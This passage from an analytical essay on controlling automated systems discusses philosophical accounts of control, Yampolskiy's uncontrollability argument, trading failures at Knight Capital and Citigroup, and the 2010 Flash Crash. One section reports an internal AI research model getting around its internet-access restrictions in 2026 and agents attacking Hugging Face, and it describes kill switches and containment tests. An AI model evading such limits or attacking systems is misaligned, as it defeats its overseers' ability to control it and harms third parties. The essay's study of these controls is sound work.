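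This supports premise 4's claim that correction can make a failure worse, but the failure is avoidable. The program could keep a running total of its own trades since the last report and add it to the reported holding. If all its orders go through as expected, it can then calculate the current error, and k = 1.2 is safe again. The running total is a small but useful model of the firm's own position. To build it, the designer has to know how late the reports are, but not how the rest of the program selects what to buy.

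### Control and reasons

An engineer can say whether a system stays on target without asking who chose the target or why. Philosophers who write about responsibility usually expect control to involve more than that. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to make things go differently, from guidance control, which does not. For example, a learner driver in a car with dual controls turns right, as her instructor wants. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have overridden her and turned the car right. She had guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go anywhere else.

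Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. The process that produces the action must be the agent's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for acting on it. The process must also be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, when acting on it, she would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and would act differently in at least some cases where she had sufficient reason to.

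Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted this account to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They apply it to the whole arrangement of people, devices and rules that produces an outcome, and they propose two conditions of their own:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
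- **Tracing.** For each outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and must also appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this view, having a person approve every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A clerk who clicks "approve" 500 times a day without reading the files adds very little control. A loan system that no one supervises case by case could still meet both conditions if it responded to the right considerations and some manager understood it well enough.

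A system can also meet one condition but not the other. The $23 million book price didn't reflect anyone's reasons, since neither seller wanted it, but one can trace it to two people who each chose a multiplying factor. Conversely, when a lender buys its scores from a vendor, the scores may track ability to repay quite well even though the vendor's engineers know nothing about the lender's customers and the lender's managers don't understand the scores. Philosophers call one possible result a responsibility gap.

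Tracking is harder to check than a cap on lending. The applicant, the lender's shareholders and the regulator may all have good reasons that conflict, and someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. The account also sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be. But it identifies a failure that the engineering definitions miss. A lender could hold its default rate at 5% by refusing everyone from certain neighbourhoods. It would be steering well by Heylighen and Joslyn's definition, even though its system would not respond to reasons that most people think matter a great deal.

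### Yampolskiy's case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends something close to the strong version of the argument for advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he tries to prove that people cannot fully control such AI without giving up safety. He focuses on what he regards as the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

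Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and stops on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it judges that a workout would do them good.

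The proof against explicit control is a paradox. If an AI is ordered to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it refuses, it has also failed to follow an order. Against delegated control, Yampolskiy argues that an adviser with exactly our values would not be much use, and that one with better values would impose them on us. The other two types are compromises that trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

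The paradox of ordering a system to disobey proves very little. A human assistant can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either, and no employer has lost control of an assistant for that reason. Yampolskiy argues that this order differs from one that is merely impossible, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because following it forces the system to break it. That is true, but a designer could exclude orders that refer to themselves, and the user would lose nothing of value.

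The argument about delegation is more serious, since people who rely on a much more capable adviser may gradually stop deciding anything. But an adviser that shares their goals can still be useful because it knows more. Deep Blue's programmers could not have chosen its moves, but they chose its goal, which was to win. The problem is harder when the goal is vague, such as "help the passenger", because whoever interprets the goal partly chooses it.

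Yampolskiy also cites Ashby as having shown that successful control requires a model of the controlled system, and argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. The doorstop and golfer examples show that the theorem is too weak to support this argument. Wentworth's version supports it better, because anyone trying to steer a superintelligence through a huge variety of tasks would come close to meeting his conditions, though it would still apply only to steering.

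Yampolskiy's standard is also very demanding. He aims to show that no one can have both safety and control with 100% certainty, and he requires certainty because he thinks partial safety is no safety when humanity's existence is at stake. Yet a one in a thousand chance of disaster is surely much better than one in ten, and he says that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI". He also accepts that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and thinks such a system could still be very beneficial with only limited risk.

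Control here therefore means perfect, guaranteed steering of a system more intelligent than the people steering it. Yampolskiy chose this hardest case because a solution to it would also work for easier ones. But a proof that the hardest case is impossible does not show that the easier ones are. Even if nobody can steer a superintelligence perfectly, a lender may still be able to steer a credit model well enough. He grants that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between to later work. Those cases include nearly all the systems that firms use to lend, trade and set prices.

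The paradox does not apply to limiting or stopping a system either, because a spending cap or an off switch does not depend on the system obeying orders. Yampolskiy mentions restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, but says that researchers generally regard them as temporary measures against a superintelligence. They may well be right that a very capable system would get round them. With a less capable system, a firm can try to find out whether such measures work by attempting to stop it, preferably before there is a need to.

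## Containment: firms that tried to stop their own systems

Containment means stopping a failure, or limiting its spread, once it has begun. According to Premise 4, firms often can't do this, because failures unfold faster than firms can correct them or because attempts at correction make them worse. Both happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. For 45 minutes, Knight's software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares the firm hadn't meant to trade, and one attempt to fix the fault spread it to more machines.

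Knight was an experienced firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Nine years of small mistakes at Knight Capital

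The software was a router that took in a customer's "parent" order, split it into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. A parent order for 10,000 shares might become 20 child orders for 500 each. The router had to stop once the completed child orders added up to the parent. Knight gradually broke this arrangement in one corner of the program:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg. It left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
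2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded so far and stopped the code when the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence. Nobody retested Power Peg, which now had no way of knowing when to stop.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would switch on only the new code.
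4. From July 27, Knight put the new code on its servers in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

The same flag now switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Early on August 1, the router received some pre-market orders, and from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had understood the first e-mail would have had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened.

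When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these were filled but did not pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

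Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The average is only a rough guide to what each extra minute cost, since the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The firm did not recover, and a competitor soon acquired it, as Min and Borch recount.

### The fix that spread the fault

At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to any unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

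The team at Knight naturally suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had received it correctly. But the fault was in the previous version. Power Peg was still present on those seven servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers could now run the defective code. Undoing the latest change is still often a good remedy. OpenAI ended its chatbot's flattery by going back to the previous model.

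This is strong evidence for the second half of premise 4, though the wrong diagnosis would have done little damage if the team had first disconnected the router from the market. Wiener had worried that operators would learn too late that they should use the off switch. Knight's managers could see that something was badly wrong, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

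People wrote every rule in Power Peg, and none of its behaviour was learned or random. An engineer who had the code and knew about the 2005 change could have predicted what it would do. The opacity was organisational, because the firm had lost track of what was on its servers. Knight's collapse therefore shows that a firm can lose control of entirely understandable software, but it is poor evidence about the dangers of machine learning.

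Knight lacked precautions that would have taken little effort. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the incident. Acting on the e-mails could also have prevented it, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. One might object that this is hindsight, since each step catches one particular mistake and a large firm could make thousands of others.

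The objection does not apply to limits at the point where orders leave the firm. A check that no parent order had produced trades for more shares than it specified would have caught the fault whatever its cause, and so would a limit on unwanted positions. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have tripped within about a second. Knight might have found $2 million too tight for normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have tripped in about 40 seconds.

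Knight relied instead on a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build such a limit, but it had not put one on the router.

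An accident in October 2011 could have prompted Knight to check whether any of its systems could send bad orders. One of its trading desks mistakenly used data left over from a weekend test to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not review its other systems for the same risk. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, one of its officials said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

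### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the limits Knight had lacked, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices firms' behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees their financial soundness.

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at the bank's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the tool the trader might have used to work out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so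 this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size in only one field, which was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

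A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others, which were soft blocks. The warning for baskets above $100 million, which might have been the most useful, was at the bottom of the list. It also depended on the missing price, so it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" is the total value of the basket.

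The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the figures for what happened to the basket next:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Passed on to the electronic trading system | $196 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm after further blocks | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
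| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Between the second and third stages, another window asked for final confirmation and gave the total as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

On these figures, the bank avoided selling more than 99% of the basket. This was partly because of its limits and partly because of the choice of algorithm, which was designed to sell in small slices over the rest of the day. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling and left time for someone to notice. Even so, the bank sold about 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

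The London desk lacked the most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, although the bank's equivalent desk in New York had had one for nine years. The hard limit for each stock was $2 billion, which the bank later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

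The staff responsible for catching such errors also failed to stop this one. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and a member of the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Meanwhile, the covering desk was checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after it was over.

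The trader found the mistake at 9:07, on a risk screen that showed a large and growing exposure in the wrong direction, and managed to cancel the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The episode lasted about 14 minutes, and about 11 minutes passed before anyone at the bank realised that the bank was the seller.

The algorithm carried out its instructions correctly. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time and never testing how an order flowed through all of them. That gap can allow a missing price in one place to disable a warning in another. The regulator considered the failures worse because both it and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls in the preceding years. The two regulators together fined the bank about £62 million.

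### Thirty minutes at Tyler Capital

Tyler Capital, the London firm where Min and Borch did their fieldwork, had a system harder to understand than Knight's or Citigroup's. Since 2014 the firm had traded only with machine learning, so software rather than people came up with the strategies. It had about 50 staff and traded mainly on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, using a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois.

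Staff in London watched this server through a network provider that had laid two cables across the Atlantic, far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor did. The trading system was unaffected and could have kept running, but the firm could no longer monitor its orders closely.

The firm learned from an automatic alert that it had lost the connection, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure written in advance. He switched to a manual monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided that it was slightly too slow to be safe, and used the firm's own kill switch, which halts its system at once. The process took just under 30 minutes. The network came back about twelve hours later, and staff then checked the system and reconciled every order.

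Min and Borch say that trading firms routinely use the kill switch when losses become excessive, but Tyler Capital used it when it had lost only the ability to monitor its trading. Knight, by contrast, kept trading when its monitoring screen fell behind on August 1. Tyler Capital's staff could stop their model without knowing why it chose its trades, so the case counts against the view that a firm loses control of a system simply because the system is opaque.

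The Tyler Capital case is less informative about whether the firm could have contained a real failure, because the model never misbehaved. In 2018 the firm hired American lawyers to help it simulate a failure, including a market panic and hostile questions from regulators. Staff had to loosen some of the system's restrictions to make the simulated disaster possible, and the lawyers judged the firm's protections "extremely strong". However, the lawyers were working for the firm. Min and Borch also think that Tyler Capital had probably gone further than most of its competitors in adopting the practices of high-reliability organisations.

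Whether 30 minutes is fast depends on what the system is doing in the meantime. Min and Borch write that it "is not fast" next to algorithms that respond in microseconds, though they expect that most firms would have reacted much sooner to a critical failure. A rough formula for the damage is

damage ≈ rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Because the model was working properly, the firm was losing roughly nothing and had time to call people together and compare its options. At Knight's average rate of loss, the same 30 minutes would have cost about $307 million. To keep the loss below $1 million at that rate, a firm would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt trading within six seconds. That is too short for a meeting and probably for one person to read an alert, so only an automatic limit can act in time. Min and Borch similarly conclude that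 trading firms may need comprehensive automated systems to support their staff.

People are still useful when the evidence is ambiguous and the harm is slow, as was the case at Tyler Capital. No automatic rule about losses or order sizes would have stopped its model that day, because both were normal.

### Thirty-five seconds at OpenAI

AI developers face the same problem with models that work for long periods on their own. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

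*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the system stops a research job. Every job has an identity number, which it sends to the software that runs a model whenever it needs output from that model. The software then checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to refuse its number. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system uses a cache, a temporary store that lets it handle the huge volume of requests.

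The design avoids two of Knight's mistakes. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models, which has few, uniform paths, because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to be a good place for a safety device. The stop therefore does not depend on the faulty job responding to it. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused and the work halts by default, whereas at Tyler Capital a person had to make that choice.

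But the 35 seconds cover only the last term in the formula. In September 2026, an internal research model got around the restrictions on its internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have helped little while they were unsure. Like Knight, OpenAI had people who knew something was wrong but no clear rule for what to do next.

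Halting a research model is easier in one way than halting a trading program, because a stopped run leaves no shares to sell. OpenAI was even able to suspend reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened its safeguards, as it reported at the time. But Control Room only prevents further output. It does not stop a model from attempting something harmful, and it cannot reverse what the model has already done.

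That is why OpenAI also tries to restrict what its models can reach. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them more widely, and continually has its strongest models try to break out. Such tests are much better than waiting for an emergency, but they can only find weaknesses that today's models can exploit.

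### Which failures the firms could have avoided

Some mistakes are inherent in running a large system. Suppose a technician installing new code misses any given server once in 1,000 times. With eight servers, about one release in 125 would miss at least one. If a colleague checks the work and catches nine in ten misses, the rate falls to about one in 1,250. A firm that releases code every week would then have a faulty release about every 24 years instead of every two and a half. The check is worth having, but a firm that operates for long enough should still expect to miss a server eventually.

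Knight could have avoided nearly all of its $460 million loss with a kind of limit it already used elsewhere, and Citigroup could have stopped its entire basket with a limit its New York office had used since 2013. Neither limit required anyone to foresee the particular mistake. Both cases therefore support the weak version of the argument but offer little support for the strong one.

Firms neglect limits partly because tight ones interrupt legitimate business. Staff loosen them when markets become volatile and may forget to tighten them again. Adding warnings does not solve this, as the list of 711 showed. A firm can review its thresholds regularly, but any threshold will let through some bad orders or block some good ones.

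A limit also has to apply to something measurable. Knight's and Citigroup's failures were easy to measure in shares or dollars, so almost any sensible limit would have caught them. But a limit on volume would not have caught OpenAI's flattering chatbot, which produced the usual amount of text, or an AI agent that does something forbidden in a few ordinary-looking steps. For such systems, a firm depends on a person or another program recognising that the behaviour is wrong, and recognition was the slow step at Citigroup and in OpenAI's September run.

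Even a perfect switch would have stopped only the firm's own system. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved over 10%, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. Citigroup's trader could cancel the bank's remaining orders, but not the trades other firms had made while prices were falling.

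## Financial markets: behaviour that no single firm directs

In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Traders first suspected that someone had mistyped an order, but later abandoned that explanation. The crash is the best-documented test of the intermediate version of the argument, that a firm can control its own system but not what many firms' systems do together.

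### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The trouble began in a futures contract called the E-Mini, which trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors who fear their shares will fall can sell E-Minis, so that gains on the contracts offset losses on the shares.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m., waiting orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The market had become less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade quickly without moving the price.

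At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shares. According to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which chose the settings for an algorithm from Barclays Capital. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had mixed manual trading with algorithms that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

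The 9% limit works if high volume means many willing buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41, sold about 2,000 of them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

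Suppose, for illustration, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and that each contract the fund sells changes hands m times before the minute is over. If the fund sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

next S = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × S)

The fund's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute when m = 1, about 1,640 when m = 5, and 9,000 when m = 10. When m is above about 11, they never settle, because each contract sold leads to more than one further sale a minute later. On the day, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 and added only about 200 to their holdings.

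The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 and another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds. Unfilled buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic circuit breaker at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price gaps between markets) bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. The strangest prices came after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices dropped, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) had to display prices at all times. Those that did not want to trade displayed absurd prices, such as offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Orders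 to trade at whatever price was available were filled at these prices.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges agreed after the close to cancel them all. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

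The fund company could read its own one-sentence rule, but it could not see the other firms' rules or know in advance how often those firms would resell its contracts to one another. Premise 3 therefore held in this case and depended very little on premise 1.

### Disagreement about the cause

The regulators' account starts with the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the sale was an ordinary hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume of 5.7 million contracts, and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. CME Group had an interest in this answer, since it also maintained that its markets had worked properly.

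The size of the fund's sale is best judged against the balance between investors who wanted to hold less and those who wanted to hold more, leaving out firms that trade in and out. Trading volume is a poor measure here for the same reason that it was a poor guide for the fund's program. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among these investors sold over 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 sold by the fund, and the buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's sales, and assuming that nobody else would have acted differently, buying would have roughly matched selling, so the sale was very large by this measure.

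The fund's program still had 40,000 contracts to sell when the exchange paused trading. It sold them by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute compared with about 2,600 before the pause, and the price rose the whole time. So once buyers had come back, the price could recover despite heavy selling that ignored it. The sale may have been necessary for the crash, but it was not enough to cause one by itself.

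Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders, whom many investors blamed for the crash, did not cause it but made it worse. They used records that show which account made each E-Mini trade over four days. They found that high-frequency traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. In a calm market, this costs a slower trader one price step, or $12.50 a contract, but when prices are falling it speeds up the fall.

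The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this research, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Other researchers can't easily check the findings because the CFTC later cut off academic access to the data. This also prevented Kirilenko and colleagues from estimating how much the fast traders' behaviour costs market makers.

Another explanation is bad information. Min and Borch describe a computer failure at the New York Stock Exchange that delayed its data by up to several seconds. The data firm Nanex argued in 2010 that the delay was the main cause, because old prices looked current and drew sell orders to an exchange that no longer had buyers at those prices. Many programs halted when their data looked wrong, and orders diverted to Nasdaq overwhelmed its systems. This helps to explain the chaos in individual shares but explains less about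 the futures, which traded on a separate exchange.

American share trading is also split between many venues, which Min and Borch count as 13 national exchanges and more than 40 alternative venues. The New York exchange triggered its own pauses for volatile shares unusually often that afternoon, but they did nothing to calm the market as a whole. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), found that the usual arbitrage between the E-Mini and a large share fund broke down shortly before the worst of the fall. People selling futures then lost access to buyers in the share market.

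In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. They alleged that on the day of the crash his program kept up to about $200 million of false sell orders in the E-Mini market, at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, but they probably weren't the main cause of the crash. He had switched the program off about a minute before the steep fall began, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash.

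These accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about which event to call the cause. That depends on what would have happened without one of them, which nobody can test. The choice matters because a regulator who blames the fund will want rules for large sellers' algorithms, while one who blames fragmentation will want the exchanges to coordinate their pauses. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, one of the official inquiry's few firm conclusions was that a large automated sale in a stressed market can trigger extreme price movements.

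The regulators had full trading records and interviews with the firms, and still needed nearly five months to publish their findings, which did not mention Sarao. Wiener feared something close to this, that people would understand events only long after understanding could have helped. But the exchange's circuit breaker did not need an explanation, because it responded to the price and would have worked the same way whoever was selling. The long disagreement is therefore good evidence that people cannot fully explain such an event, but much weaker evidence that they cannot contain one.

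Other crashes have been even harder to explain. In October 2014, the price of US government bonds soared for six minutes and fell back over the next six for "no apparent reason", according to Min and Borch.

### A cascade of stop-loss orders

Many stop-loss orders from small investors reached the market on May 6. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Brokers often recommend it as a way to limit losses.

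Suppose a share trades at 100 and ten investors have each placed a stop-loss order of the same size, at 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 90. Bad news takes the price to 99, which triggers the first order. If each sale pushes the price down by 0.8, the first takes it to 98.2, and the fall stops before it triggers the order at 98.

If each sale instead pushes the price down by 1.2, the first takes it to 97.8, which triggers the order at 98. That sale takes the price to 96.6, which triggers the order at 97. This continues until all ten orders have been carried out and the price is 87. The news and the orders are the same in both cases, but the total fall is 13 instead of 1.8.

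The cascade runs to the end if each sale lowers the price by at least the gap between the stop-loss orders, which is 1 here. If each sale lowers it by only 0.99, the cascade stops at once. The booksellers' loop on Amazon had a similar threshold, but either seller could have worked it out from public prices. In a share market, investors don't see one another's stop-loss orders. The effect of each sale also depends on the number of buyers. If it is inversely proportional to the buying orders available, it rises from 0.8 to 1.2 when a third of those orders disappear. On May 6, over 99% of the buying orders in the E-Mini disappeared.

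Testing a stop-loss rule on past prices would miss this cascade, just as a similar test would have missed the booksellers' loop. Someone who had every investor's orders and a good estimate of how much each sale lowers the price could in principle predict the cascade by subtraction. But that knowledge is spread over many firms that have good commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

Real cascades are less regular than this. Buyers may arrive because the price has fallen, as they eventually did in 2010, and a wide gap between order prices can end the fall. If nobody had left an order between 96 and 92, the second cascade would have stopped at 94.2.

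### When every firm protects itself

Min and Borch warn that the kind of precautions trading firms take can protect each firm and still make the market less stable. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly trading firms, banks and hedge funds, along with some exchanges and regulators. The firms they interviewed typically tested strategies on past data, increased the size of new ones gradually, and had kill switches for times of severe market stress.

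To see how, suppose that in the stop-loss example 12 equally active market makers stand ready to buy, and each has a rule to pause if the price drops suddenly. With all 12 present, a sale moves the price by 0.8. If four pause, the remaining eight have to absorb the same sales, and a sale moves the price by 1.2, enough to set off the cascade. The further fall may then make more of them pause.

If only one of the four firms stays in the market, the effect per sale is still about 1.07, so the cascade still happens. Two would have to stay to bring it below 1. Each would risk buying into a collapse, and most of the benefit would go to others.

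The firms that withdrew on May 6 gave the regulators sensible reasons. They couldn't tell whether the prices were real or came from faulty data. Some were near their risk limits, and some doubted their computers could handle the volume. Others feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

They also feared that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. The exchanges set the threshold for cancellation, 60% below the earlier price, only after the market had closed, so nobody could allow for it while trading. Suppose a firm had bought 1,000 shares at $15 in a company that had been trading at $40, then resold them at $25. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the resale. The firm would then have had to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 to deliver to its buyer, losing about $15,000. The cancellations protected the many small investors who had sold for pennies,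 but fear of cancellation discouraged the buying that would have made such low prices less likely.

The interviews are good evidence of how trading firms manage their own risks. The evidence that these practices destabilise markets comes largely from the official records of 2010, when several other things were also going wrong. Nobody has measured how much of the fall the withdrawals caused. But the firms paused trading after the futures fell and before individual shares reached their worst prices, which suggests that the pauses may have contributed to those prices.

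If Min and Borch are right, it will not be enough for each firm to control its own system better. Perrow warned that safety devices can create new interactions, but he was mostly thinking of devices inside one plant with one owner. In a market, the engineer who installs a safeguard and the people it harms work for different companies. Since 2018, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls, test their systems and avoid contributing to a disorderly market. The law largely lets firms decide what "effective" means, and Min and Borch think a firm could comply formally without making the market much more stable.

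### Small crashes every day

Events like the one on May 6 are rare, but smaller ones are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and early 2011. That is about 14 per trading day, the figure that Min and Borch give. The paper defines a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same movement upward.

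Johnson's group took these events as a sign that markets have a fast regime in which programs mostly interact with one another, since people cannot react that quickly. The speed is not in doubt, but it does not show that many programs were involved, because a single large order can also push a price through ten levels in a fraction of a second if few orders are waiting on the other side.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined the most volatile months of roughly the same period and blamed mini flash crashes on market rules and fragmentation. American rules normally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. But a trader can mark an order as an intermarket sweep, which tells the exchange to fill it immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The rules protect only the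 best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones are available on others.

To the extent that they are right, many small flash crashes are not collective behaviour in the sense of premise 3. In each of these, one firm sent an aggressive order that the rules allowed, and a regulator could make such crashes rarer by changing the rules. The count of 14 a day is therefore a poor measure of how often markets behave in ways that no one controls.

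The harm also seems small. If 14 events a day were spread evenly over, say, 5,000 shares, each share would have about one every 17 months. Someone who sells $10,000 of shares at the bottom of a 1% dip loses $100, and the buyer gains it. Kirilenko and colleagues write that even crashes like the one in 2010 temporarily shake some participants' confidence but probably do little to impair how markets allocate resources and risks. That judgement is reasonable for a fall that reversed in half an hour, but it would not apply to one that bankrupted a clearing house or a large bank before prices recovered.

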